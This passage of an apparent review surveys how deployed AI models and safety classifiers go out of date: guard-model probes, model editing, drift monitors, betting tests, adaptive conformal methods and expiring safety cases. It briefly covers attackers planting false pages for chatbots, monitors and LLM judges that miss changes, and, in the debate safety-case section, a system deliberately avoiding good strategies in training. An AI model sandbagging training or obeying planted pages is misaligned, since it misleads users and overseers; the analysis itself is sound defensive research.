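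To achieve this, the library needed new labels for about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases, if the changed posts were spread evenly. If the fine-tuned model still relied on the old labels, as its fall in performance suggests, the comparison shows how much worse a model does when it isn't updated, not that a library beats retraining. The library's clearest advantage is speed, since new labels take effect without another training run. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on whether the library is accurate, balanced and up to date. A mislabelled case can affect every similar post.

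Another option is to keep a guard model as it is and correct its verdicts afterwards. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) do this using the guard model's internal activity, which contains more information than its verdict. They trained small statistical models, called probes, to estimate from this activity how likely each verdict is to conflict with the deployer's policy. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and another "unsafe" ones. The system reverses a verdict if the estimated chance of a conflict is above 50%.

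Agreement with the deployer's policy rose in all six combinations of three guard models and two datasets. The largest gain was from 78.7% to 92.0%, and the smallest was from 93.2% to 94.5%. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the guard models had missed. For the combination with the largest gain, the share of safe items blocked also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%.

The method works only if the deployer has access to the guard model's internal activity, which a model available only over the internet usually doesn't provide. The gains measure agreement with GPT-5 Nano's labels for what the deployer's policy required, although a check against human labels gave broadly similar results. Sandoval and Topcu also simulated 100 cases of drift, and updating the probes was enough to restore performance in 79 of them, typically with about 600 new labels. But they simulated drift by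 adding new kinds of harmful content while keeping the policy the same, which is closer to a change in the mix of inputs than to a change in the rules.

### Editing compared with retraining

Editing a model is attractive when one fact has changed and the rest of the model works well. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried ten editing methods on three small code models that kept suggesting outdated functions. The most effective method made the models use the new function on 98% to 99% of the prompts used for the edits, but on only 58% to 74% of other code that needed the same function.

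The edits also changed the models' behavior on unrelated code, where they chose the same function as before only 49% to 55% of the time. Lin and colleagues then restricted each edit to the layers that mattered for the function in question. This raised the figure to between 80% and 88%, and each edit took about four seconds.

Another method used a simple list of outdated functions and their replacements. When a program found an outdated name in the model's output, it inserted the new one and had the model continue from there. On code other than the edited prompts, this produced the right function about 97% of the time, compared with 74% to 84% for the improved editing method. But it slowed down the output, and the arguments after the new name were often wrong.

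Facts keep changing, so a deployed model would need many edits. The evidence on this is mostly discouraging:

- *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested got worse in the long run as edits accumulated.
- In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method's overall score on an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.
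- In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), one common method had almost no accuracy left after 50 to 100 medical updates, while another, AlphaEdit, still performed moderately well after 100.

*KLOD* (2026) also reviews earlier findings that repeated editing can make a model forget previous edits and weaken its reasoning. Making the edits together seems to help. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared 10,000 edits made one after another with the same number made in one batch, and only the batch remained effective. A developer could therefore keep an untouched copy of the model and apply the full list of edits to it in one batch each time the list grows, though the list would still have to include every relevant change.

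Retraining doesn't require such a list, but the new model is released months after its data ends. Training on newer data also doesn't always replace an old answer, as the unsafe library versions showed.

Fine-tuning an existing model on a small set of new examples is faster, but it can make the model worse at what it already does well. In one case that their probes could not repair, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned a guard model. The fine-tuned model found 6.3 percentage points more of the unsafe content, but in four of five runs it blocked more safe content than their standard allowed. Refitting the probes to the new model with 300 more labels solved this in all five runs.

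The delay and the side effects suggest supplying recent facts and rules from outside the model, where developers can correct a mistake at once, and leaving lasting changes to the next round of training. Editing the model may be useful for a few important facts if the system cannot search and the developer tests unrelated answers afterwards.

### Wrong sources and unrecorded changes

A model that follows its context will also follow mistakes in it. Suppose a model learned every correct answer in training, and 2% of those answers have since changed. If it ignores the supplied text, it is wrong 2% of the time. If it always follows the text, it is wrong as often as the text is. A source with a 3% error rate would make the system worse overall, even though it would fix nearly all the outdated answers. Real models don't learn every answer in training, so a source with that error rate could still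 help them.

A better system would weigh the source against what it learned in training, but this is difficult for the changes that matter most. Perplexity, for instance, dismissed true reports of Maduro's capture. Making a model accept surprising reports more readily would fix that answer but also make it easier to fool. Attackers could publish false pages for a chatbot to find, much as they register packages under made-up names that models produce. Following the supplied text counted as success in the medical and programming tests because it came from genuine guidelines and official documentation, but following a planted page would be a failure.

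A developer can reduce this risk by restricting the sources. For questions about EU law, the developer could supply only text from the Official Journal, which an outsider can't easily alter, but would still have to keep that text current. For example, a genuine copy of the AI Act from June 2026 gives the wrong date for the high-risk requirements.

Some changes aren't recorded in any document the model could be given. Phishers don't announce that their writing has improved, and people rarely publish a notice when an informal norm changes. When a navigation system sends many drivers down a side road, the resulting travel time can't be looked up in advance. A live traffic feed can report it only after the queue has formed, which is too late for the drivers in it.

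## Can the change be detected?

Developers can fix an outdated answer only after someone notices that the correct answer has changed. They can easily log every prompt and reply, but they learn the correct answer to only a few prompts, because a person usually has to supply it. When only the correct answers have changed, developers cannot detect the change from the logs alone.

### Why the logs are not enough

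Suppose the correct answer has flipped on 10% of prompts since the test, but users send the same mix of prompts as before. No calculation on the old test data and the new prompts can tell this situation apart from one where nothing has changed, because the data have the same distribution in both. Adding the model's replies, confidence or internal activity doesn't help, since a fixed model computes all of these from the prompts and perhaps some random numbers. Any alarm based on such data is therefore equally likely to go off whether or not the answers have flipped. If the developer allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the alarm has at most a 5% chance of going off when the answers have flipped.

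Garg and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that old labelled data and new inputs determine a model's new accuracy only if they are consistent with just one P(y|x) in deployment. So no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Their method learns a confidence threshold from the old data and predicts that accuracy equals the share of new inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds that threshold. In world B the model is as confident as before, so the method would still predict 98% accuracy.

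A developer can calculate the new error rate by making an extra assumption, but the result depends on which assumption they choose. Suppose a clinic's classifier predicts illness whenever a patient has a certain symptom. In the test data, half of the patients are ill, and the symptom occurs in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the error rate is 20%. Later, 78% of patients have the symptom. The new error rate is about 22% if the developer assumes covariate shift and 14% if they assume label shift. Without either assumption, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

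Both assumptions rule out concept shift, so neither can help detect it. A more useful assumption is that when the correct answer changes, the change leaves a trace in the inputs. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably make more people ask about it, and a jump in questions about a subject is a good reason to check the answer. But a tax rule can change without a jump in questions, and attackers try to avoid leaving traces.

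### Monitors for safety classifiers

Two studies from 2026 tested ways to monitor classifiers that check prompts or posts for harmful content.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a way to monitor the scores of four classifiers without labels. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set and raised an alarm if the two distributions differed too much. In 800 runs with five kinds of shift, it detected 86.8% of the shifts, taking about 40 prompts on average when it used the latest 100 scores. But the reference prompts were benign and most of the new prompts were harmful, so Leong notes that the result shows how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The alarm could have gone off even if a classifier had judged every harmful prompt correctly.

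After an alarm, Leong's system tried to restore coverage by reweighting old examples to resemble the new prompts. To calculate the weights, it trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal representations. For three of the four classifiers, the simple model separated old and new prompts perfectly, which pushed every weight to its lower limit, so the reweighting had no effect. The system gave no warning of this failure. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage by 20.5 and 33 percentage points for two classifiers on one kind of shift. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on mixed production traffic unless the monitor was recalibrated on similar traffic.

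Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran several monitors side by side in *DriftGuard*. They trained a classifier on older online comments from the Civil Comments collection and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017.

| Monitor | Needs human labels? | Change | Alarm level | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in overall text | No | 0.0775 | 0.30 | No |
| Classifier's average uncertainty | No | +0.0065 | 0.03 | No |
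| Average predicted chance of toxicity | No | −0.0007 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | Yes | +3.25 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Yes | +1.23 points | 0.5 points | Yes |

Only monitors that used human labels raised an alarm, which is consistent with the limit on what can be learned from logs. However, a rise in identity attacks is a change in the mix of comments, and it doesn't show that the verdict on any particular comment had changed.

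The alarm level for overall text difference, 0.30, was also very high. When Xin and colleagues moved a classifier to DynaHate, a different dataset of hate speech written to fool classifiers, the text difference was 0.2796, too low to set off the alarm. The classifier's uncertainty, which can be measured without labels, did set off an alarm. A lower alarm level for text would have caught this shift but might have caused more false alarms elsewhere.

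Detection was useful in these experiments because it showed Xin and colleagues when to update their classifiers. They retrained each classifier on 800 recent examples, favouring examples it was likely to get wrong. The share of toxic comments caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Choosing the examples also required labels, which Xin and colleagues acknowledge may be late or missing in live use.

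### Betting on labelled examples

Once the developer has some correct answers from deployment, worlds A and B no longer look the same. The developer could have experts check a few random replies each day and test whether the error rate is still 2%. But an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated every day, will almost certainly give a false alarm eventually, whereas a test based on betting avoids this problem.

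Imagine a bettor who starts with £1 and bets on whether the next reply will be wrong, at odds that are fair if the error rate is 2%. If she suspects that the rate has risen to 11.6%, her best bet multiplies her money by 5.8 after a wrong reply and by about 0.902 after a right one. If the rate is still 2%, her average return is

0.02 × 5.8 + 0.98 × 0.902 = 1

so she can't expect to gain. If the rate has risen to 11.6%, her money typically grows by about 12% per label and passes £20 after roughly 30 labels.

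Suppose she stops as soon as she has £20. In a fair game her average money stays at £1, so her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. In general, if an alarm rings when the money reaches £1/α, the probability that it ever rings falsely is at most α, however often the developer checks. Mathematicians call this Ville's inequality.

A conformal test martingale is a bet of this kind that doesn't require knowing the old error rate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a version that works in three steps:

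1. Score each labelled example by how badly the correct answer fits the model's output.
2. Calculate p, the share of examples so far with a score at least as high, breaking ties at random. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the money by a function of p whose average over that range is at most 1, such as 1.5 − p.

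When correct answers change, more of them fit the model's output badly. Small values of p become common, and the money grows.

A standard martingale can also respond to harmless changes, such as a new mix of prompts. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) therefore compares each example only with others that have the same correct answer. A rise in the number of flu cases doesn't affect this test, but a new strain with different symptoms does. A second test uses only the correct answers and detects changes in how often each one occurs.

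Vovk tried both bets on 9,298 images of handwritten digits. The concept shift bet started at 1 and reached about 10 billion. It began climbing in the last 2,007 images, which had originally been a separate test set. The label shift bet ended above 10^18. These results are strong evidence that both the appearance and the frequency of the digits changed.

Vovk defines concept shift as a change in P(x|y), the distribution of inputs given the correct answer, which covariate shift usually changes too. If more users wrote in Welsh, Vovk's test could raise an alarm even though every prompt kept its correct answer.

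### Separating harmless from harmful change

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, deal with covariate shift by running two bets at once. One uses only the inputs. The other uses labelled examples, and it begins to reweight them once the first bet shows that the inputs have changed. If the weights correct for the change, the second bet stays quiet. If it still raises an alarm, the developer looks at the first bet to find the reason:

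- If the inputs look unchanged, WATCH diagnoses concept shift.
- If the inputs have changed too, it diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to correct.

In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed but coverage stayed above its 90% target. A standard martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted to the change and did not. In tests of harmful concept shift on three datasets, WATCH raised an alarm after about 115 to 190 labelled examples, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A comparable method that tracked coverage errors directly took 475 to 813 examples.

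The diagnosis is less reliable when inputs and answers change together, as they probably did for the Riemann hypothesis. Both bets would then grow, and WATCH would attribute the change to the inputs. The experiments also used fairly small neural networks, and Prinster and colleagues leave large language models and agents to future work.

A long period without change can also slow detection. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) explain that a bettor who bets before the change tends to lose money and must win it back afterward. Standard martingales also add new examples to the comparison group, so examples from after the change gradually come to look normal. Their method uses a fixed comparison group and divides the starting money among many bettors, who each start at a different time. When 4,000 to 8,000 examples preceded the shift, it detected the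 shift two to five times faster than earlier methods.

Some delay in detecting a change is unavoidable. Liu, Prinster and Orabona proved that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited, the delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change. Their experiments used scores from inputs alone, because labels "usually arrive late or not at all". The experiments therefore did not test detection of changes that affect only the correct answers.

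### The cost in labels

Large changes can be detected with a small sample. Among 100 random replies, a developer would expect 2 errors at the old rate and about 12 if the rate has risen to 11.6%. An alarm set to go off at six or more errors has a 1.5% chance of a false alarm and a 98% chance of detecting the rise.

Small changes are far more expensive. If the correct answer flips on 0.1% of prompts, the error rate rises from 2% to 0.1% + 0.998 × 2% = 2.096%. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a 90% chance of detection,

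labels needed ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.00096² ≈ 180,000

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 90%. At 100 labels a day, this would take about five years, and many other answers would change in that time. The calculation also assumes the developer knows the old error rate exactly. If the old rate comes from a test set, the developer needs about twice as many new labels and a test set of the same size.

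Such a change can still matter. A system that answers 10 million prompts a day would receive 10,000 affected prompts daily and get about 9,800 of them wrong.

**Targeted sampling** can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the developer sorts prompts into 100 equally common subjects, and all the prompts whose correct reply has flipped fall within one subject. The error rate for that subject rises from 2% to 11.6%. The developer could mark 120 replies per subject and raise an alarm if any subject has ten or more errors. This would detect the change about 90% of the time, with less than a 2% chance of a false alarm across all 100 subjects. It takes 12,000 labels, a fifteenth of the number needed for random sampling.

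The saving disappears if the flips are spread evenly over the subjects. But a single label is enough to detect a change if the developer checks the right question, so it is worth an expert's time to list common questions whose answers could change, such as those about tax rates and the names of office holders. Developers could also check prompts that a model answers differently with and without search, though this would miss changes that the search failed to find.

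**Late labels** delay detection further. If experts mark 20 replies a day and each verdict takes 30 days, the first 100 labels for replies sent after a change take about 35 days to arrive. The experts also need to judge each reply by the rule that applied when it was sent. If a rule changed on 1 March and they apply the new rule to replies from February, the monitor will place the change in the wrong month. User complaints may arrive sooner, but people who don't know that a rule has changed won't complain about an outdated answer.

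**Outdated judges** can hide the change altogether. Developers often use a language model as a judge to mark replies because it is much cheaper than an expert. If the judge learned the same old answers as the deployed model, it marks outdated replies as correct, and the measured error rate stays at 2% when the true rate is 11.6%. If the judge has learned half of the changes, the measured rate is 6.8%. If the developer updates the deployed model but not the judge, the judge marks correct new answers as wrong, much as an outdated benchmark does.

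The proof about worlds A and B also applies to such a judge. If the judge has no information from after the change, its verdicts depend only on the prompts and replies, so they have the same distribution in both worlds. A judge that searches the web can detect the change if it finds the new answer and treats it as correct.

Judges can also fail for simpler reasons, such as a tight limit on response length. When Leong limited three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to 16 tokens (pieces of words) per response, none gave a valid score in 100 attempts. A monitoring system that replaces missing scores with a default would hide these failures.

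### Do agents notice for themselves?

An agent gets feedback from its actions, so it might notice a change before its developer does. Three benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents cope with changes, but they differ in how much the agent can see.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, collected the release histories of 515 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. The latest versions had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. They then had a language model make realistic updates to 123 servers and tested agents on 201 tasks before and after the updates. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the agents, planning errors rose by 34.1% and reasoning errors by 35.6%.

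The agents received descriptions of the updated tools, so the change was visible in their input. The decline may therefore have come more from difficulty using the new tools than from failure to notice the change. Consistent with this, adding or modifying tools reduced performance the most, while removing redundant ones made little difference.

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks whose conditions change partway through, such as when prices change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the 227 tasks. Agents often continued with a plan based on the old conditions, misjudged what had changed, or failed to check that their new plan had worked. Some tasks became impossible, and the agent had to tell the user so. Newer models might do better, and training on similar tasks helped a model with only 4 billion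 parameters reach 27.2%.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to testing concept shift, because the agent's instructions don't reveal whether or when the rule it must learn will change. In each episode, the agent sees a series of cases, for instance in healthcare or finance, and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines the best action. Partway through, the benchmark replaces one factor in the rule with another and reverses the effect of a third. The agent sees how well its choices did and can also try invented cases to learn the rule.

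| Model | Score (random choice = 0, perfect = 100) | Changes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0% |

When the rule changed, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points for the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance. By the end, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that allowed the comparison, agents described the same rule before and after the change. They were worse at noticing when a factor's effect reversed than when a new factor replaced an old one.

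Failure to notice the change explains only part of the low scores. When the rule stayed the same, the average score across all eight models was only 6.2 points higher, and GPT-6 Sol's score barely improved. Many agents had not fully learned the first rule. The benchmark also hid earlier cases from the agents, except those they had invented themselves. Showing them all the earlier cases raised the average score by 9.4 points.

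Agents that repeated an old test after the change were more likely to recognise the change. Repeating a test keeps the input the same, so a different result is direct evidence of a new rule. But in an average episode, only about 7 of GPT-6 Sol's 99 tests repeated one from before the change. Requiring agents to run more tests raised the average number from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by 2 points.

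## What can still be guaranteed when the correct answer moves?

A developer who can't notice every change immediately may still want to limit how many wrong answers users get in the meantime. No method can guarantee such a limit without assuming something about how the correct answers change or how soon feedback arrives. The oldest results assume that the correct answers change slowly.

### How far back to look

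When correct answers drift slowly, recent examples are almost as useful as new ones. Suppose a developer compares several models on the last r labelled examples. Their error rates on these examples can differ from their error rates today for two reasons. With few examples, chance plays a large part. This statistical error is about c/√r, where c is larger when the developer is choosing from a richer set of models. With many examples, some are out of date. If at most a share Δ of the correct answers changes between one example and the next, this drift error is at most about Δr. The total is

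error ≤ c/√r + Δr

The sum is smallest when r = (c/2Δ)^(2/3). With c = 1, this gives:

| Drift per example (Δ) | Best window (r) | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 290 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 0.00001 | about 1,360 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |

The bound depends on the cube root of the drift rate Δ, so drift that is ten times slower only roughly halves it. Looking back too far raises the bound. At the faster drift rate, a window of 10,000 examples gives a bound of 1.01, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

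Because Δ measures change per labelled example, a developer can lower it by labelling faster. Suppose 2% of prompts get a new correct answer each year. With one label a day, the best window is about 440 days and the bound is 7.2%. With 100 labels a day, the best window is about 94 days and the bound is 1.5%.

These figures apply only to small sets of models. The value of c grows with the square root of the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers a set of models can produce. If c were 100, the bound at Δ = 0.0001 would be 1.9, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The calculation is therefore of little use for retraining a whole language model, but it can help a developer choose between a few candidates or track the error rate of one.

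### When nobody knows the drift rate

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) traces this theory to Helmbold and Long's work in the early 1990s. They assumed that some rule available to the learner is always exactly right, and asked how quickly the correct rule could change before the learner could no longer track it. Long later showed that a learner can keep its error near √(dΔ), where d is the VC dimension. With d = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, that is about 1%, ignoring constants. If no available rule is perfect, the best general guarantee grows with the cube root of dΔ, as in the window calculation.

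The early methods needed a known limit on Δ to choose the window, and developers seldom have one. Hanneke and colleagues instead extend the window into the past for as long as some rule still makes few mistakes on it. They also proved that the share of mistakes can fall to zero if the total change grows more slowly than the number of predictions. For one simple family of rules, they showed that this condition is also necessary. If 2% of answers keep changing every year, a learner using that family can't be guaranteed to reach an error rate of zero, however long it runs.

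*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) solves the harder case in which no rule is perfect. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each step, it compares the models' error rates on the latest r examples with those on the latest 2r. If chance could explain the differences, it doubles the window, and otherwise it stops. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give, apart from a very small extra term.

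No algorithm can do much better in general. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) describes a matching lower bound for the related problem of estimating how often each outcome occurs. It also extends the adaptive method to cases where new outcomes can appear, such as purchases from an online shop that keeps adding products.

An adaptive method gets close to the best achievable error, but the developer still needs a limit on the drift to quantify that error. Past data may not justify such a limit, particularly when attackers choose what to change.

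Sudden changes also take many new labels to recover from. Suppose 10% of answers flip at once and c is 1. After s new labels, using only examples from after the flip gives a statistical error of 1/√s, while keeping the old examples leaves a drift error of about 0.1. The new examples are therefore better on their own only after about 100 labels.

### Feedback after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the limit on drift altogether. Their method requires the correct answer after every prediction instead. It adjusts the size of conformal prediction sets to control how often they miss the correct answer. A setting α_t determines the size of the set in round t, with smaller values giving larger sets. After each round, the method updates it:

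α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and miss_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001.

The setting can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss. Above 1, the set is empty, so it always misses. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the setting's total movement equals γ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number. Because the movement is limited, so is the difference:

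distance of the miss rate from α ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

If the setting starts at 0.1, the bound after 10,000 labelled rounds is 0.91/100, or about 0.009, so the method misses between 909 and 1,091 times. This holds for any sequence of answers, even one an adversary chose.

But the misses can cluster when users most need the filter, such as during a new phishing campaign. If the setting starts at 0.1, the method can miss 12 times in a row before the setting falls below zero. Those misses make up only 0.12% of the 10,000 rounds. The run of misses can be longer after a long easy period. After 900 successes in a row, the setting would reach 1, and 112 misses in a row could follow. The miss rate over all 1,012 rounds would still be 11%, close to the target.

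Average coverage can also hide differences between prompts. In the earlier yes-or-no example, flips on 10% of prompts reduced coverage from 90% to 82%. To get back to 90%, the adaptive method could give both answers on 44% of prompts. If it did this equally often for changed and unchanged prompts, coverage would be 94% on the unchanged ones but only 50% on the changed ones.

Coverage doesn't measure usefulness either. A system could ignore the question and still have 90% coverage by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and giving no answer the tenth time.

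Gibbs and Candès tested their method on forecasts of how much share prices would move each day. It performed well on all 12 stocks they examined, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for which a fixed setting failed during the 2008 financial crisis. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. With their step size of 0.005, the method could have missed on 23 days in a row from its starting setting, which would have lowered coverage in such a window by less than five percentage points.

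A later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds coverage over short intervals without needing to know the size of the shift in advance. The bound requires some smoothness in the data and is looser when the best setting moves a lot within the interval.

Controlling the long-run average too tightly makes the sets keep growing and shrinking even when nothing in the world has changed. Over a million rounds with a 10% miss rate, the number of answers that even ideal sets miss typically varies by about 300 through luck alone. The adaptive method with the settings above must stay within 91 of the target, so it has to correct for luck as well as for real changes.

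Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that every method with such a tight limit has a drawback of this kind. If the allowed deviation in the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can stay within the limit and still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction when nothing changes. Their algorithm uses the ordinary prediction sets and intervenes only when the total number of misses is about to break the limit. This seems a better choice for a developer who expects long stable periods, although it still controls only the average miss rate.

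### Changes of limited size

Without feedback, a developer may still be willing to assume that the probabilities won't move far. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, combine this assumption with a correction for covariate shift. They reweight the old examples to match the new mix of inputs, then assume that P(y|x) moves by at most a stated distance ρ. They calibrate the prediction sets to a higher coverage than the target to allow for the worst change within that distance.

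The simplest guarantee uses total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any group of answers. If this distance is at most 0.05, coverage can fall by at most five percentage points, so a developer who wants 90% coverage calibrates for 95%. Once this limit reaches 0.1, guaranteeing 90% coverage requires prediction sets that contain every possible answer.

The limit must hold at almost every input, so the method is unsuitable for many of the changes described earlier. When phishers learned to write well, the chance that a clumsy message was phishing fell from 20.9% to 2.7%. This distance of 0.18 is already too large for useful sets at 90% coverage. When the answer to a question flips from a certain no to a certain yes, the distance is 1. The method is better suited to gradual changes in uncertain outcomes, such as a rise in a patient's risk from 20% to 24%.

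Ai and Ren build on a method by Cauchois and colleagues that assumes a limit on the distance between the old and new data as a whole. They say it is often too cautious because it treats changes in the inputs and in P(y|x) alike. But it works better than theirs when a few answers flip outright. If the inputs stay the same and the answer flips on 2% of prompts, the overall distance is 0.02, and calibrating for 92% coverage keeps average coverage at 90% or more. Coverage may still be almost zero on the prompts whose answers flipped.

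*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a similar guarantee for planning in changing environments. It widens the calibrated limit so that coverage holds for any new distribution of scores within a stated radius. In all of these methods, the developer must choose the radius. Ai and Ren note that the change in P(y|x) cannot be identified without new answers. The same is true of λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

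A developer can still report how much change a system could withstand. For example, the report might say that coverage stays above 90% as long as no probability moves by more than five points. A doctor or a fraud expert can assess that claim, even though the old data can't confirm that the condition will hold.

### When the answer can change before feedback arrives

If correct answers can change arbitrarily before feedback arrives, no learner can guarantee better results than guessing. Suppose a fair coin toss decides the correct answer to each yes-or-no question, and the system learns the result only after replying. Nothing it has seen helps predict the next toss, so every method is wrong half the time on average. For any method, there must therefore be some sequence of answers on which its expected error rate is 50% or more.

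Hanneke and colleagues prove a version of this limit for more gradual change. In their proof, a line through the centre of a circle separates the points labelled yes from those labelled no. Before each round, the line turns by a fixed angle in a random direction. If each turn changes the answer on a share Δ of the points, the learner's average error rate is at least Δ or 50%, whichever is smaller.

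This doesn't contradict Gibbs and Candès' guarantee, which is about how often the set of answers includes the correct one, not how often a single answer is correct. On the coin-toss questions, a single answer is right half the time. To reach 90% coverage, a method that always gives at least one answer must give both possible answers on 80% of the questions.

The limit applies only to questions whose answers can change in this way, and only if nothing in the input reveals the new answer. If the system has to guess between two equally likely answers on 1% of prompts and gets all the others right, its overall error rate is about 0.5%. The limit no longer applies to a prompt if a search finds the new answer before the system responds.

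### Reversible and irreversible errors

An error rate of 0.5% may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations but not for an agent that can delete a company's only copy of its records. Even at an error rate of 0.01%, an agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. If a single mistake is unacceptable, the agent should be judged by how bad its worst decision could be. Adaptive conformal inference gives a bound that holds even for the worst-case sequence of data, but it limits only the average error rate over time, not the harm from any one decision.

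In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change in such a situation, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

The formal goal uses h for the largest loss that one decision can cause, k for the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T for the total number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss should grow no faster than

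h × k × √T

For a system that makes one decision a day and retrains every night, k is 1. Ignoring constants, the bound allows a total loss of 10 times the maximum daily loss over 100 days, and 100 times over 10,000 days. The bound on the average daily loss therefore falls from a tenth of the maximum to a hundredth. But it still allows the maximum loss on the first day, so it gives no protection if one such day is too many.

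Christiano argues for this goal but does not prove that neural networks meet it. The standard proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, but Christiano expects a similar result to hold for them in practice. The goal is also relative to an aligned model of similar ability, which could itself be out of date. Retraining helps with concept shift only if the feedback reflects the new answers, and an outdated judge's feedback would not.

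Small errors can also add up. Christiano describes a world in which every big change happens in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do great harm there if people didn't understand what the pieces added up to. A gradual change in social norms could be like this, since no single conversation with an assistant matters much.

Developers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. An agent could archive files for 30 days before deleting them, or need a person's approval for large payments. The delay has to be longer than it takes to discover that the rule has changed. If labels take 30 days to arrive and experts need another week to confirm a problem, a 30-day archive is too short.

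*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends back a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre, which limits what a series of bad actions could achieve. In training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a judge rewards the winner. This training continues after release to keep the error rate within an agreed limit.

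They say that this part of the argument fails when a few errors could cause great harm, because retraining would come too late. Even in the low-stakes setting, they don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. One missing piece is a way to show that the system isn't deliberately avoiding good strategies during training. The argument also depends on judges who reliably reward correct answers, so if the correct answers changed, the judges would have to find out before the system could be trained on the new ones.

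### Safety cases with an expiry date

No theorem covers everything that can change after a frontier model's release, but a developer can still state what its safety claim depends on and when that claim expires. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation do this in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

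The safety case sets an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million. Its scope describes the system, how people will use it, the argument's assumptions and any excluded uses. The scope can include a time limit, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues give two years as an example. They also recommend listing the changes that would require a new version of the safety case, and checking the important figures after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise says the argument should cover a system from development through use after release.

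How long a safety case should remain valid depends on how fast correct answers change. Suppose a model has a test error of 2%, the objective is to keep its error rate at or below 3%, and 2% of prompts get a new correct answer each year. If the developer never updates the model and its mistakes are spread evenly, the error rate reaches about 3% after six months and 5.8% after two years, so the safety case should expire after six months. That date relies on an assumed rate of change, which could be wrong, but stating the assumption in the safety case lets a reviewer challenge it before release.

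The earlier examples show which parts of a safety case would help:

- **New laws.** A two-year expiry date would not have caught the delay to the EU AI Act's requirements. A rule that any amendment in the Official Journal triggers a review would have.
- **Effects of scale.** The side road in the navigation example is faster only while fewer than 1,000 drivers take it. A scope that set this as the maximum would have prevented the developer from relying on the small trial for a full release.
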